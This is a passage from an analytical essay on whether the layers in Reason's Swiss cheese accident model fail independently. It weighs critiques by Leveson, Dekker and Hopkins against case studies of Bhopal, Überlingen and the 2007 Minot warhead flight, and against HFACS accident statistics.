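Culture scores had no significant correlation with the rate of worker injuries in either year. That fits Reason's distinction between individual and organizational accidents and suggests that a company can't judge its defences against a disaster by counting injuries. Morrow and colleagues caution that their survey cannot establish that culture caused any of these results. Poor results could also affect culture, since staff may lose confidence in their managers after a run of bad inspections.

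Culture surveys have performed worse in other predictive tests. Hjellvik and Sætrevik (2020), in *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, registered their predictions before analysing data from the crews of chemical tankers. They expected survey answers, including attitudes to safety and reporting, to predict the number of reports and safety events in the following year, but the data did not support their model.

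*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares a Dutch air force squadron's culture survey with the investigation of a helicopter accident. In 2013, 31 of the squadron's 76 members completed the survey, which described crews who were open with each other and took account of their own limitations. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post while taxiing. According to the accident investigation, the crew were irritated and distracted but did nothing about it, and the co-pilot noticed the post and decided not to mention it.

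The survey's picture of the crews was too favourable, but one answer did give some warning about uncorrected problems. When asked what happens after a safety report, 39% chose the description in which nothing changes, more than chose any other. The investigators found that another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier.

One accident is far too little evidence for the title's claim that such assessments inversely predict safety. A squadron with an excellent culture will sometimes have an accident, and investigators who know the outcome tend to find faults that a survey would miss. Antonsen had made a similar comparison earlier, in *Assessing safety culture*, between a 2003 survey of the Norwegian oil and gas platform Snorre Alpha and investigations of a gas blowout there in 2004. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues report that this survey also mispredicted what the investigators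 found.

None of these studies tested whether layers were defective at the same time, which is the prediction that matters most for correlated holes. A better test would survey safety culture at many organizations and inspect several layers at each one on the same day. If culture is a shared source of defects, sites with poor scores should have more layers defective at once, and defects in different layers should be closer to independent among sites with similar scores. The researchers would also have to record budgets and staffing, because either could produce the same pattern.

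### Permission to act and power to act

Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as a mechanism. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people can take, understand and regard as legitimate, but does not perform those actions. For example, a culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept short-term losses to avoid a catastrophe.

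Kroll and colleagues make the same point about the space shuttle Challenger. A few engineers had noticed the hole and warned repeatedly that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressures at the contractor and at NASA kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protection and real influence over decisions as well as permission to speak.

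Kroll and colleagues also describe a case that resembles Barings. A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond holdings, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Reason's diagnosis of Barings, that nobody was alarmed enough, seems incomplete for this case. Kroll and colleagues blame incentives for short-term profit as well as a culture that rejected unwelcome information.

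If they are right, improving culture alone may not strengthen any layers. Suppose a hospital encourages its nurses to report that the old pumps have no dose limits, but the purchasing manager can ignore every report. The nurses speak up more often, but the pumps stay the same. Giving the nurses power to withdraw a pump would also achieve little if they were afraid to use it. Because culture and authority depend on each other, culture may pass the test for a shared source in some organizations but not in others.

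This disagreement is partly about words. Reason counted an organization's structures, controls and policies as one side of its culture, and thought them easier to change than people's beliefs. But the practical difference is considerable. Managers who think of culture as attitudes will commission surveys and training, while Kroll and colleagues would have them ask who can stop a launch and what that person risks by doing so. They apply this to AI by asking what use a security audit is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it.

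### One decision that strengthens many layers

If a shared source can weaken every layer, improving it can strengthen them all. A change that halves the failure probability of each of three otherwise independent layers cuts the probability that all three fail together to an eighth of its previous value.

Kroll and colleagues find an example in site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate. If a service exceeds this limit, engineers can delay the launch of new features. Leaders can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. The commitment supports everyone who wants more time to test or repair something, whichever layer they work on. Kroll and colleagues note that it depends on leaders seeing reliability as good for business,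 and think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

*Engineering a Safety Culture* describes a similar commitment about blame at British Airways, which told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they reported, except in rare cases of recklessness. Crews filed more than three times as many reports in 1995 as in 1990. Between the first halves of 1993 and 1995, reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds. Without a comparison airline, it is hard to know how much of this fall the reporting scheme caused. But a pilot's report can reveal a fault in training, procedures or equipment, so one decision about discipline helped the airline find holes in many layers.

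The scheme needed the crews' trust to work. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped run two such schemes, warned that punishing one person for what they reported could stop others from reporting. The airline would then lose its warnings about all those layers at once.

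## Does the model treat the layers as independent?

Critics say Reason's model treats the layers as independent, even though he traced the holes in many layers to the same managers. The most prominent critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, whose earlier experiment with John Knight showed that separately written programs fail together. In a 2011 article that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she called the Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model of the 1930s. She wrote that "independence of the barriers is assumed", as is some randomness in whether the holes line up.

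Hopkins replies that the model leads investigators to organizational causes. He accepts that layers often depend on each other in practice but says this is not the model's fault.

### Leveson's evidence

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, makes the charge while discussing probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts combine the probabilities of separate events to estimate the chance of an accident. Her main example is the chemical plant at Bhopal, India, where a release of poisonous gas in 1984 killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. A refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber, a flare tower, water sprays and various instruments were all out of operation at once. An analyst who assumed these failures were independent would have dismissed the combination as too unlikely to consider. Leveson writes that Reason "does the same", and quotes his 1990 book, also called *Human Error*,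 as saying that the chance of an accident passing through gaps in all the defences at any one time is "very small indeed".

Layers can be strongly correlated and still rarely all fail at once, so that sentence doesn't prove her point. In the invented organization with a good and a poor state, three layers failed together on 55 occasions in a million. Most people would call that very small, although it is 55 times the figure for independent layers. Reason also wrote in 1990 that one poor decision by executives could cause problems in several departments, which is hard to reconcile with independence. But he didn't estimate how much more often this would make the layers fail together, so a reader who wanted a number might well have multiplied the layers' separate failure rates, as if they were independent.

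Leveson's account of Bhopal itself is more persuasive. Managers turned off the refrigeration to save money, then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to suit the warmer tank. Under pressure from Union Carbide to reduce losses, the plant halved its maintenance and operating staff. It also abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe-washing that the Indian government blamed for the accident. Without the pressure to cut costs, several layers would probably have been stronger, so that pressure passes the test for a shared source. But it does not explain every hole. The water sprays reached 40 to 50 feet when the gas was escaping at 108 feet, and the scrubber could handle less than half the pressure it met. A larger operating budget would not have corrected these design faults unless managers had spent it on rebuilding the equipment.

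In a simpler, invented example from the same book, a tight budget leads the builders of an offshore oil platform to use inferior materials in its foundation, supporting frame and deck, and a single wave then breaks all three. Leveson also discusses the *Titanic*, where the belief that the ship was unsinkable probably contributed to the excessive speed, the poor watch for icebergs and the shortage of lifeboats.

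These examples show that treating layers as independent can be badly wrong, but not that Reason treated them that way. Leveson's criticism of risk assessment is also too sweeping, since nuclear analysts use beta factors because they expect some failures to have a common cause. She acknowledges many well-intentioned efforts to include management and safety culture in the calculations, but considers none of them effective.

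### Dominoes and slices

H. W. Heinrich introduced the domino model in 1931. His five dominoes were a worker's social environment and ancestry, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each one knocks over the next. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that Reason's model is the same chain, only with slices of cheese in place of dominoes, and that in both models each event is necessary and sufficient for the next.

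If the failure of one layer is sufficient for the failure of the next, a model cannot also treat the layers as independent, because they all fail whenever the first one does. Three such layers, each failing 1% of the time, would fail together once in 100 occasions, whereas three independent layers would do so once in a million.

The two charges can be read more charitably as complaints about the same omission. Drawing an accident as a chain connects each event only to its neighbours, and multiplying probabilities treats the events as unconnected. Neither method can represent a shared cause, such as a budget cut that weakened four layers at once.

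Hopkins calls the comparison with dominoes a serious error. When one of Reason's layers fails, the next will normally stop the hazard, so each failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. Hopkins adds that even Heinrich didn't think accidents worked like dominoes, since he wrote that many things could break the chain. In *Safety III*, Leveson had accused another theorist, Erik Hollnagel, of straw man arguments. Hopkins quotes her definition of the term and says that it fits Leveson's own treatment of Reason.

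He is right about the logic, but it doesn't show whether the layers are independent. Any one layer could have prevented the accident, whether the layers failed by coincidence or because of the same budget cut. Hopkins himself cites the Macondo blowout as a case of dependent layers. Its failures even looked somewhat like a row of dominoes, because the crew's trust in the cement weakened their monitoring and their late response disabled the blowout preventer.

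Hopkins answers five of Leveson's criticisms in the body of his essay but addresses independence only in a footnote. Two of the five are that the model discounts systemic factors and that it overlooks causes that arose years before an accident. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson makes these criticisms of event chains in general, without naming Reason. She counts Reason's model as an event chain, though, so Hopkins can reasonably defend it, and his answers are good. A company's budget is a systemic factor, and a latent condition may be years old. Leveson later remarks in *Safety III* that design errors do not seem to be included. This is also mistaken about Reason's theory, which counts designers among the people who create latent conditions.

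### Layers that weaken each other

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, objected that the picture leaves out how layers interact. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), he wrote that layers are neither constant nor independent, and that they can support or erode one another. The pharmacists who check doses with special care when nurses are short-staffed are an example of support.

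*Pure Reason*, Dekker's 2025 obituary of Reason, describes an example of erosion. Hospitals tried to stop people interrupting nurses who were giving out drugs by putting the nurses in booths or in bright vests that said "do not disturb". According to Dekker, this made interruptions more likely, because colleagues could find the nurses more easily. He gives no figures, but if he is right, the hospitals added a layer that weakened an existing one, the nurse's concentration. Multiplying the failure rate of the vests by the nurses' old error rate would then give the wrong combined failure rate, because the vests changed the error rate.

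Dekker's wider complaint is that the model is static and explains little about how latent failures build up. Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, but Dekker thought the drawing still showed the result of erosion and not the process. The process matters for correlated holes because a slow decline in an organization can weaken several layers over the same period. An investigator who sees only the final arrangement of the holes may not notice, for example, that they all grew during the same two years of staff cuts.

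Hopkins rejects Dekker's related claim that the model belongs to a Newtonian view of the world, in which knowing the causes would let us predict the future. He argues that accident investigators only need to find out what would have prevented the accident, not predict the future. This is a fair defence of investigations, but it does not answer Dekker's point that layers affect each other.

Larouzee and Le Coze summarize a 2004 classification by the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, which divides accident models into three groups. Simple linear models, such as Heinrich's, explain an accident as an ordered series of events and encourage people to remove one of its causes. Complex linear models explain it as a combination of unsafe acts and latent conditions and encourage people to strengthen the defences. Systemic models are dynamic, with causes and effects acting on each other. Hollnagel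 put the Swiss cheese model in the complex linear group. Leveson disagrees, because she sees no real difference between Reason's model and the simple linear models. She regards Hollnagel's own approach as linear too.

The criticism that the model is linear is separate from the criticism that it treats the layers as independent. An arrow can pass straight through several slices whether their holes are independent or have the same origin. The arrow cannot show feedback, such as a checker becoming careless because the alarm has always worked. Hollnagel's remark about prevention is more relevant to holes that share a source. Managers who think mainly of strengthening defences may add a fourth layer with the same weaknesses as the other three. In the two-state example, such a layer reduced accidents about 12-fold, instead of the 100-fold that managers would have expected from an independent layer.

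Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model is systemic because it covers the whole organization, including its senior decision makers. They add that one could even argue that Reason depicted the influence of those people better than his critics did. This is a reasonable defence of his drawings from the 1990s, but not of his 2000 drawing, which leaves the decision makers out.

They also say that, as far as they know, the criticisms concern only that last drawing. This is not quite right, because Leveson based her claim that the model treats the layers as independent on a sentence from Reason's 1990 book. Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some of the criticism had commercial motives, because the Swiss cheese model had created a market for safety consulting and rivals wanted to replace the model. Reason had a commercial interest too, having founded a consultancy with Wreathall in the early 1990s,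 but neither side's interests affect whether the layers are independent.

### The hunt for latent offenders

Leveson thinks the model puts too much emphasis on operators' errors. Mark Young, Steven Shorrock and two colleagues made almost the opposite complaint in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, a 2004 paper for air safety investigators. They argued that some organizations applied the model so rigidly that investigations could become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders". They thought the main cause in some cases might have been human error in the traditional sense.

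Reason had raised the same worry in 1997, when he wrote that the pendulum might have swung too far towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Both complaints can be justified, because they concern different users of the model. For example, an airline that stops at pilot error and one that blames every slip on its head office could both be using the Swiss cheese model.

The complaint by Young and his colleagues also affects the evidence for shared sources. Every large organization has tight budgets, imperfect training and some poor decisions, so a determined investigator can always find a latent condition. If investigators then attribute several holes to it, their reports will make the layers look more closely connected than they were. A budget cut in the year before an accident should count as a shared source only if it passes the test for one.

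### How people read the picture

Perneger tested whether people who used the model agreed on what it meant. He recruited volunteers at a conference on health care quality and through websites, and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they were very or quite familiar with the model. They judged 23 possible interpretations of the unlabelled diagram, covering the slices, the holes, the arrow, active errors and ways to make the system safer. On average they agreed with Perneger's reading on 15.3 of the 23, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. On the five items about holes they averaged 2.7, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

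Larouzee and Le Coze note that only 30% of respondents identified an active error as one of the holes. About half correctly saw the arrow as a path towards an accident, while the others thought it led to an error. Most believed that repairing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier. At least in this group, then, the picture had not led many people to favour more layers.

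Perneger's survey covered five topics, but not whether the holes depend on each other, so it is only indirect evidence about independence. It does suggest how people could come to assume independence, since few respondents recognized that the holes include latent conditions. Someone who thinks of every hole as a separate slip by a different person has little reason to expect the holes to have a common origin. However, the respondents were volunteers, and Perneger judged their answers against his own reading of the model.

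Teaching material can encourage the assumption more directly. A training guide from the Welsh health service, Improvement Cymru's *Reasons Swiss Cheese Model* (2023), calls the model complex linear, as Hollnagel did, and describes Swiss cheese as having "randomly placed holes each randomly sized". A statistician would draw randomly placed holes in each slice to represent independence, although few readers of a training guide will think of them in those terms.

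AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in the US patient-safety glossary, warns that the model may give the impression that the slices and their holes are independent, when they may not be. For example, hospitals have several checks to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. In an emergency, the surgeon may not have seen the patient before the operation, a rushed technologist may mislabel the X-ray, and staff may not mark the surgical site. The emergency weakens all three checks. The hospital's managers did not create it, but they decide how well the checks work under pressure.

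### Communicating, analysing and measuring

Reason, Hollnagel and Jean Pariès reviewed the model in 2006 for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. Their report, *Revisiting the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents*, distinguished three uses for it: communicating ideas about safety, analysing accidents, and measuring how safe an organization is. The distinction helps with the dispute over independence because each use requires a different amount of information about how the layers are connected.

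A manager who uses the picture to explain that accidents usually have several causes doesn't need to assume that the layers are independent, because the explanation is true either way.

An investigator who wants to know why the layers failed can use the picture as a reminder to examine each one. But to look for a common origin of the holes, she needs something like the triangle in Reason's elaborated 1997 figure.

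Reason helped develop Tripod, a method of measuring safety for Shell that used a list of general failure types as indicators of an organization's condition. An organization can use such a list to find poor maintenance or training before anyone is hurt. But estimating the probability of an accident from the results also requires an assumption about how often the layers fail together, and the Swiss cheese model doesn't include one.

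The 2006 report also admitted that no "crucial experiment" could lead anyone to reject the model, and said it was never meant to be a scientific model on that level. Larouzee and Le Coze accept this and defend the model as a picture that people with different kinds of expertise can share. Reason similarly wrote in 2008 that practical usefulness mattered more than finding a single right view of accidents.

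If this defence is right and the model is compatible with any pattern of failures, then the model is not evidence that layers are independent or that they are correlated. More specific claims can still be tested, such as the claim that management is an important shared source of defects. If inspectors found that defects in the layers of many organizations coincided no more often than chance would produce, this would count heavily against that claim, but it would not refute the model.

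### Theory, picture and arithmetic

Reason's theory predicts correlated holes, contrary to Leveson's charge, because from 1990 onwards he traced weaknesses in different layers to the same decisions and, later, to the same culture. The theory's weakness is that he never said how strong the correlation should be, so it can't be used to predict whether there will be twice as many accidents as independence implies or 50 times as many.

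The criticism that the model treats the layers as independent is fairer when applied to the simplified picture than to the theory. A row of slices shows neither that the holes are independent nor that they have a common origin, and AHRQ evidently thought people likely enough to assume independence that the impression needed correcting. Hopkins is defending the theory when he says that dependence is not the fault of the model. People use the picture mainly to communicate, so it is reasonable to blame the picture if it often misleads them. How often it does so is unknown, because nobody seems to have asked a sample of users whether they think one hole makes another more likely.

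People who multiply failure rates because of the picture are making a mistake that Reason's theory should have warned them against. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 sets out the correct calculation for a fire on a ship. One layer is the good material condition of the ship, and another is a watchstander who should contain a fire early. If poor training or low standards affect both, then the probability that both fail is:

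P(both fail) = P(poor material condition) × P(watchstander fails, given poor material condition)

This formula is always correct. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would replace its second term with the watchstander's average failure rate. The article attributes the presumption of independence to the Swiss cheese model itself, but analysts can make this mistake without the model, and Leveson gives no example of one who made it because of Reason.

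A correct estimate of the chance that two layers fail together can still leave out other ways an accident could happen. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second of which an operator was supposed to open if the first one failed. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. When the operator tried to open the first valve, it stayed shut, but the indicator lights came on because they showed only that power had reached it. The operator therefore left the second valve closed, and the system exploded.

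## What accidents and accident statistics show

If Reason is right, investigators should often be able to trace holes in different layers to the same source. They have named a likely source in three well-known cases: cost-cutting at the Bhopal chemical plant in 1984, management decisions before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002, and a loss of attention to the nuclear mission before the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads across the country in 2007. Each case still has to be checked, layer by layer, to see whether the named source produced the holes.

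### Bhopal: cost-cutting and idle equipment

The Bhopal plant stored methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water and was used to make pesticide. Refrigeration should have kept the tanks at about 0°C, where any reaction would be slow. According to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), escaping vapour should have passed through a scrubber, which would neutralize at least some of it, and a flare tower, which would destroy the rest.

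As Leveson's account showed, none of the three was working when water entered a tank in December 1984, but they had gone out of service at different times. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, dates the loss of the refrigeration to June 1984, the scrubber to 23 October and the flare to a few days before the accident. It describes the scrubber as out of order. Union Carbide's own inquiry instead said that the scrubber went into standby after the unit stopped producing, according to *UCC's Report*, a page of extracts published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a campaign group. The tanks still held 183,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, about 83 tonnes, at 15 to 20°C.

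Cost-cutting explains the refrigeration shutdown at Bhopal better than it explains the shutdowns of the scrubber and the flare. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide* accuses one manager of shutting down all three systems, but says he did so to save money only in the case of the refrigeration. It says he turned off the scrubber because production had stopped and dismantled the flare for repairs. These campaigners had a strong motive to blame greed for all three shutdowns, so their account of the other two is fairly credible. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) similarly cites a report that the plant had shut off safety systems "for reasons of economy or for maintenance". According to the same report, cost-cutting had also put untrained people in critical areas.

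Without the pressure to save money, the refrigeration would probably have been running. It is less certain that the flare would have been working, because pipes corrode in profitable plants too. A larger maintenance staff, though, might have prevented the corrosion or repaired it sooner. The scrubber might have been on standby regardless of the budget if managers thought it unnecessary when the unit was not producing.

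The plant's finances may also have affected the scrubber in a less direct way. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that sales were much lower than expected and that the pesticide cost four times as much to make at Bhopal as in the United States. The company had decided to close the plant and ship it out of India, and the accident happened during its last production run. Managers who expect to dismantle a plant have less reason to keep its safety equipment ready, so the finances could plausibly have affected all three systems, but nobody has shown that this influenced the decision about the scrubber.

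A missing rule better explains why the three shutdowns overlapped. The refrigeration had been off for about half a year and the scrubber for 40 days, so an ordinary flare repair lasting a few days left the tanks with none of these protections. If the plant had required at least one of the three to be ready whenever the tanks held methyl isocyanate, managers would have had to restart the refrigeration or the scrubber before dismantling the flare. The managers in Jan Hayes's study took this kind of step when they found a layer missing. Such a rule might not have prevented the disaster, because the scrubber was too small for a release of that size, but running the refrigeration would have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time.

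Investigators never settled how the water got into the tank. According to BTW Media, a trade outlet, Union Carbide later suggested that someone had introduced it deliberately, while the Indian trial court accepted that it had flowed back through pipes during washing. The answer matters greatly for assigning blame but less for explaining the holes in the safety layers, because the three systems had already been out of action for between a few days and six months when the water entered.

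### Überlingen: one controller and a night of maintenance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A centre in Zurich run by Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, was controlling both planes. BFU, the German accident investigation agency, reconstructed the events almost second by second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

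About 25 minutes before the collision, technicians began planned work on the centre's computers. They put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed the visual alert that warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. They also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. One of the two controllers on duty had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights, leaving his colleague in charge of the whole airspace.

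A delayed Airbus then approached Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. To guide it in, the controller had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales. He tried to telephone the airport, but the backup line did not work either, and trying to get through distracted him from the two aircraft above.

The visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert on their own system with just over two minutes left, and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The Zurich controller saw the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend, at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart.

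Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance devices on both aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the device, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. An alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if the devices had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed their device if the controller had not spoken first. Either layer alone would therefore probably have prevented the collision. The device worked independently of all ground equipment, but its protection depended on the crew obeying it, and they had just received the opposite instruction from a controller they trusted.

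Two aspects of Skyguide's management could each be a shared source of weakness: the practice of leaving one controller alone and the maintenance. The table applies the test to each, assuming that the other layers perform as they did that night.

| Layer | What happened | With a second controller at work | Without the maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's radar watch | He saw the conflict too late | Stronger | Probably stronger |
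| Check by a second controller | The colleague was resting | Stronger | No change |
| Visual conflict alert | The work had removed it | No change | Stronger |
| Telephone warning from Karlsruhe | The lines were off for most of the time | No change | Stronger |
| On-board collision avoidance | One crew obeyed the controller instead | No change | No change |

Each of the two candidate shared weaknesses affected at least two layers, but neither accounts for the failure of all five. Even Karlsruhe's warning, which came from a different organization, depended on telephone lines that Skyguide could switch off. Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but its rules required it to coordinate first with the controller it could not reach.

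The on-board device failed for reasons largely outside Skyguide's control. International rules and manufacturers' guidance were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against the device's advice but also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions.

The practice of leaving one controller alone developed gradually. Zurich had once scheduled three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third rested. A staff shortage reduced the roster to two, but controllers kept taking long breaks, and management tolerated this for years. The shortage also cut refresher training from twice a year to once. Europe as a whole had about 12% too few controllers, so Skyguide was not solely responsible for the shortage.

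Poor planning made the maintenance more dangerous. Skyguide had recently set up a unit to assess the risks of such changes, but nobody told it about the work. The written instructions did not explain which functions the controllers would lose, and neither controller had read them. Two extra staff were in the room to help, but the controller did not know their role.

The missing risk assessment connects the two candidates, staffing and maintenance. A competent assessor would have asked who would notice a conflict while the alert was off, and might have kept both controllers at work, warned Karlsruhe about the telephones or chosen another time. The lack of an assessment therefore passes the test for more layers than either candidate does alone. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted it had not been running its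 controller training and safety management properly.

The BFU did not list the maintenance among the causes. It judged the reduced radar good enough for safe operation and said controllers must be able to work without the visual alert. But it also wrote that the alert would have given the controller ample time to separate the aircraft. These judgements are compatible, because a permitted way of working can still make an accident more likely.

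Some of the problems that night were coincidences. The Airbus was late, and the backup telephone had a fault, which the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* attributes to incorrect programming. Neither problem would have mattered much if a second controller had been in the room.

### Minot: four checks that nobody made

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried twelve cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and crews should have removed all the nuclear warheads, but six missiles still had theirs. According to UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours.

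The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, traces the error to a late change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different set of six missiles but did not update the documents crews worked from each day. Those documents still listed a set that nobody had prepared for the flight.

Four groups should have found the warheads before take-off: the crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's ground crew chief and the flight crew. None checked properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those happened to be harmless. The aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew there followed the procedure and discovered the warheads.

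These were four repetitions of one check, in which different people should have looked at the same missiles to answer the same question. Anything that made looking seem unnecessary could defeat all four. The Board found that the procedures had decayed over many years:

- The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began. To save time, crews had started connecting the missiles to the towing vehicle while it was still under way.
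- Crews had once marked harmless missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones. At Minot, the marking had shrunk to a sheet of paper somewhere on the rack.
- The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign a form each time they handed over bomber weapons.
- Some crews did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant that they had to look at it.

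Air Force inspectors were another safety layer, but they had not noticed the decay. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's inquiry, told senators of the inspections that "the scope is too thin". An inspection could involve preparing as few as one aircraft.

The Board linked all this to a decline in attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War. B-52 crews estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and the training course for new crews included no nuclear flights. In 1990, the bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command, whose four-star commander's main daily concern was nuclear weapons. By 2007, nobody above the rank of colonel focused daily on the bombers' nuclear mission. The Board thought many of the individual changes were reasonable but found that nobody had considered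 their combined effect.

If attention had stayed high and everything else, including the faulty documents, had been the same, each crew would probably have been more likely to look. Declining attention therefore passes the test for all four checks and for the inspections. This case is closer to Reason's idea of a culture that reaches every layer than Bhopal or Überlingen is, perhaps because its layers were so alike.

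The faulty documents might instead explain why all four groups skipped the checks. The groups believed that they were handling harmless missiles, and the Board accepted this as a possible reason. However, the checks existed to catch this kind of mistake, and the same checklist applied whatever the missiles contained. The Board also talked to other crews and found widespread confusion about the procedures, so the checks had evidently been weak before anyone made a mistake in the paperwork.

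Four missed checks in a row are some evidence of weakness even without these interviews. If each group independently skipped its check one time in ten, all four would skip theirs on only one move in 10,000. Live missiles seldom appear on a list of harmless ones, so the first known case would be unlikely to coincide with four such rare skips. Skipping was more likely to have been common. If each group skipped four checks in five, with no further dependence between them, all four would skip theirs on 41% of moves, as in the poor state of the two-state example.

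Although the crew at Barksdale belonged to the same Air Force, their check worked. The shared weakness evidently left each check some chance of success, so it is closer to that poor state than to the total failure the beta-factor model assumes.

### Who diagnosed the decline

Some of the people who made this diagnosis had argued for years that the Pentagon was neglecting nuclear weapons. The Defense Science Board had issued similar warnings in 1998 and 2006. Those warnings may have been successful predictions, or they may be a sign that the Board would have blamed neglect for almost any nuclear accident.

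A second panel, the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, wrote that investigations had revealed an erosion of focus, expertise, resources and discipline. It also cited a 2006 incident in which the military mistakenly shipped missile components to Taiwan. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized this panel for moving from investigation to promoting nuclear weapons, and partly blamed its instructions from the defense secretary, who had asked the panel to strengthen international understanding of the US deterrent as well as to examine how the Air Force controlled its weapons.

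The missile force is a rough comparison. Units that operated intercontinental missiles had stayed focused on their nuclear mission and still signed for each warhead. This fits the Board's explanation, but the Air Force said it kept the signatures because these warheads regularly leave the base.

*Progress Report on Nuclear Enterprise*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Defense Science Board judged the Air Force's reforms since 2008 effective in correcting many deficiencies and rebuilding the nuclear culture. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* notes that the same review found serious problems remaining. If a loss of attention had weakened many layers, restoring it should improve them, and something like this seems to have happened. But the Air Force was also correcting its procedures directly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from attention. The reviewers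 had also helped to inspire the reforms they were judging.

### Links between levels in 523 accidents

Larger samples could show whether such patterns are typical. The most relevant studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a checklist based on Reason's model. Analysts read an accident report and record which of 18 categories of failure were present. The categories form four levels, which from top to bottom are the organization, supervision, the conditions that promote errors, and the crew's unsafe acts.

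Li and Harris (2006), in *Pilot error and its relationship with higher organizational levels*, applied HFACS to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. They found links between neighbouring levels from the organization down to the crew. *Routes to failure* (Li, Harris and Yu, 2008) summarizes the largest effects. Deficient organizational processes and climate were associated with a thirteenfold increase in inadequate supervision. Poor crew resource management (teamwork and communication among the crew) was almost 13 times as likely when supervision was inadequate.

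Li and colleagues then studied 41 civil accidents and serious incidents in Taiwan between 1999 and 2006. They found 16 significant links between neighbouring levels, using a strict threshold to allow for the large number of comparisons. These were some of the strongest:

| Higher-level failure | Lower-level failure | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Poor resource management | Inadequate supervision | 10 |
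| Poor organizational processes | Inadequate supervision | 9 |
| Inadequate supervision | Poor crew resource management | 8 |
| Poor crew resource management | Errors and violations by the crew | 30 to 40 |

Poor organizational processes, which include time pressure, bad scheduling and inadequate safety checks by management, were linked to all four kinds of supervisory failure, as one would expect of a shared source. Organizational climate, the category closest to safety culture, had no significant link to any of the four. This is only weak evidence against Reason's emphasis on culture, because a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 41.

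Li and colleagues describe an odds ratio of ten as meaning that a failure is ten times more likely, but this confuses odds with probability and overstates the difference. Suppose 20 of 41 accidents involve poor resource management, and 16 of those 20 also involve inadequate supervision. Of the other 21 accidents, 6 involve inadequate supervision. The odds are 16 to 4 in the first group and 6 to 15 in the second, which gives a ratio of ten. The probability of inadequate supervision is 80% in the first group and 29% in the second, so it is a little less than three times as likely in the first.

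The links also connect levels of an organization, not layers of protection. They correspond to the triangle in Reason's elaborated 1997 figure, in which organizational factors lead to unsafe acts. If poor processes make several kinds of failure more common, it follows from the averaging formula that those failures will tend to coincide. Neither study measured how often one layer failed when another did.

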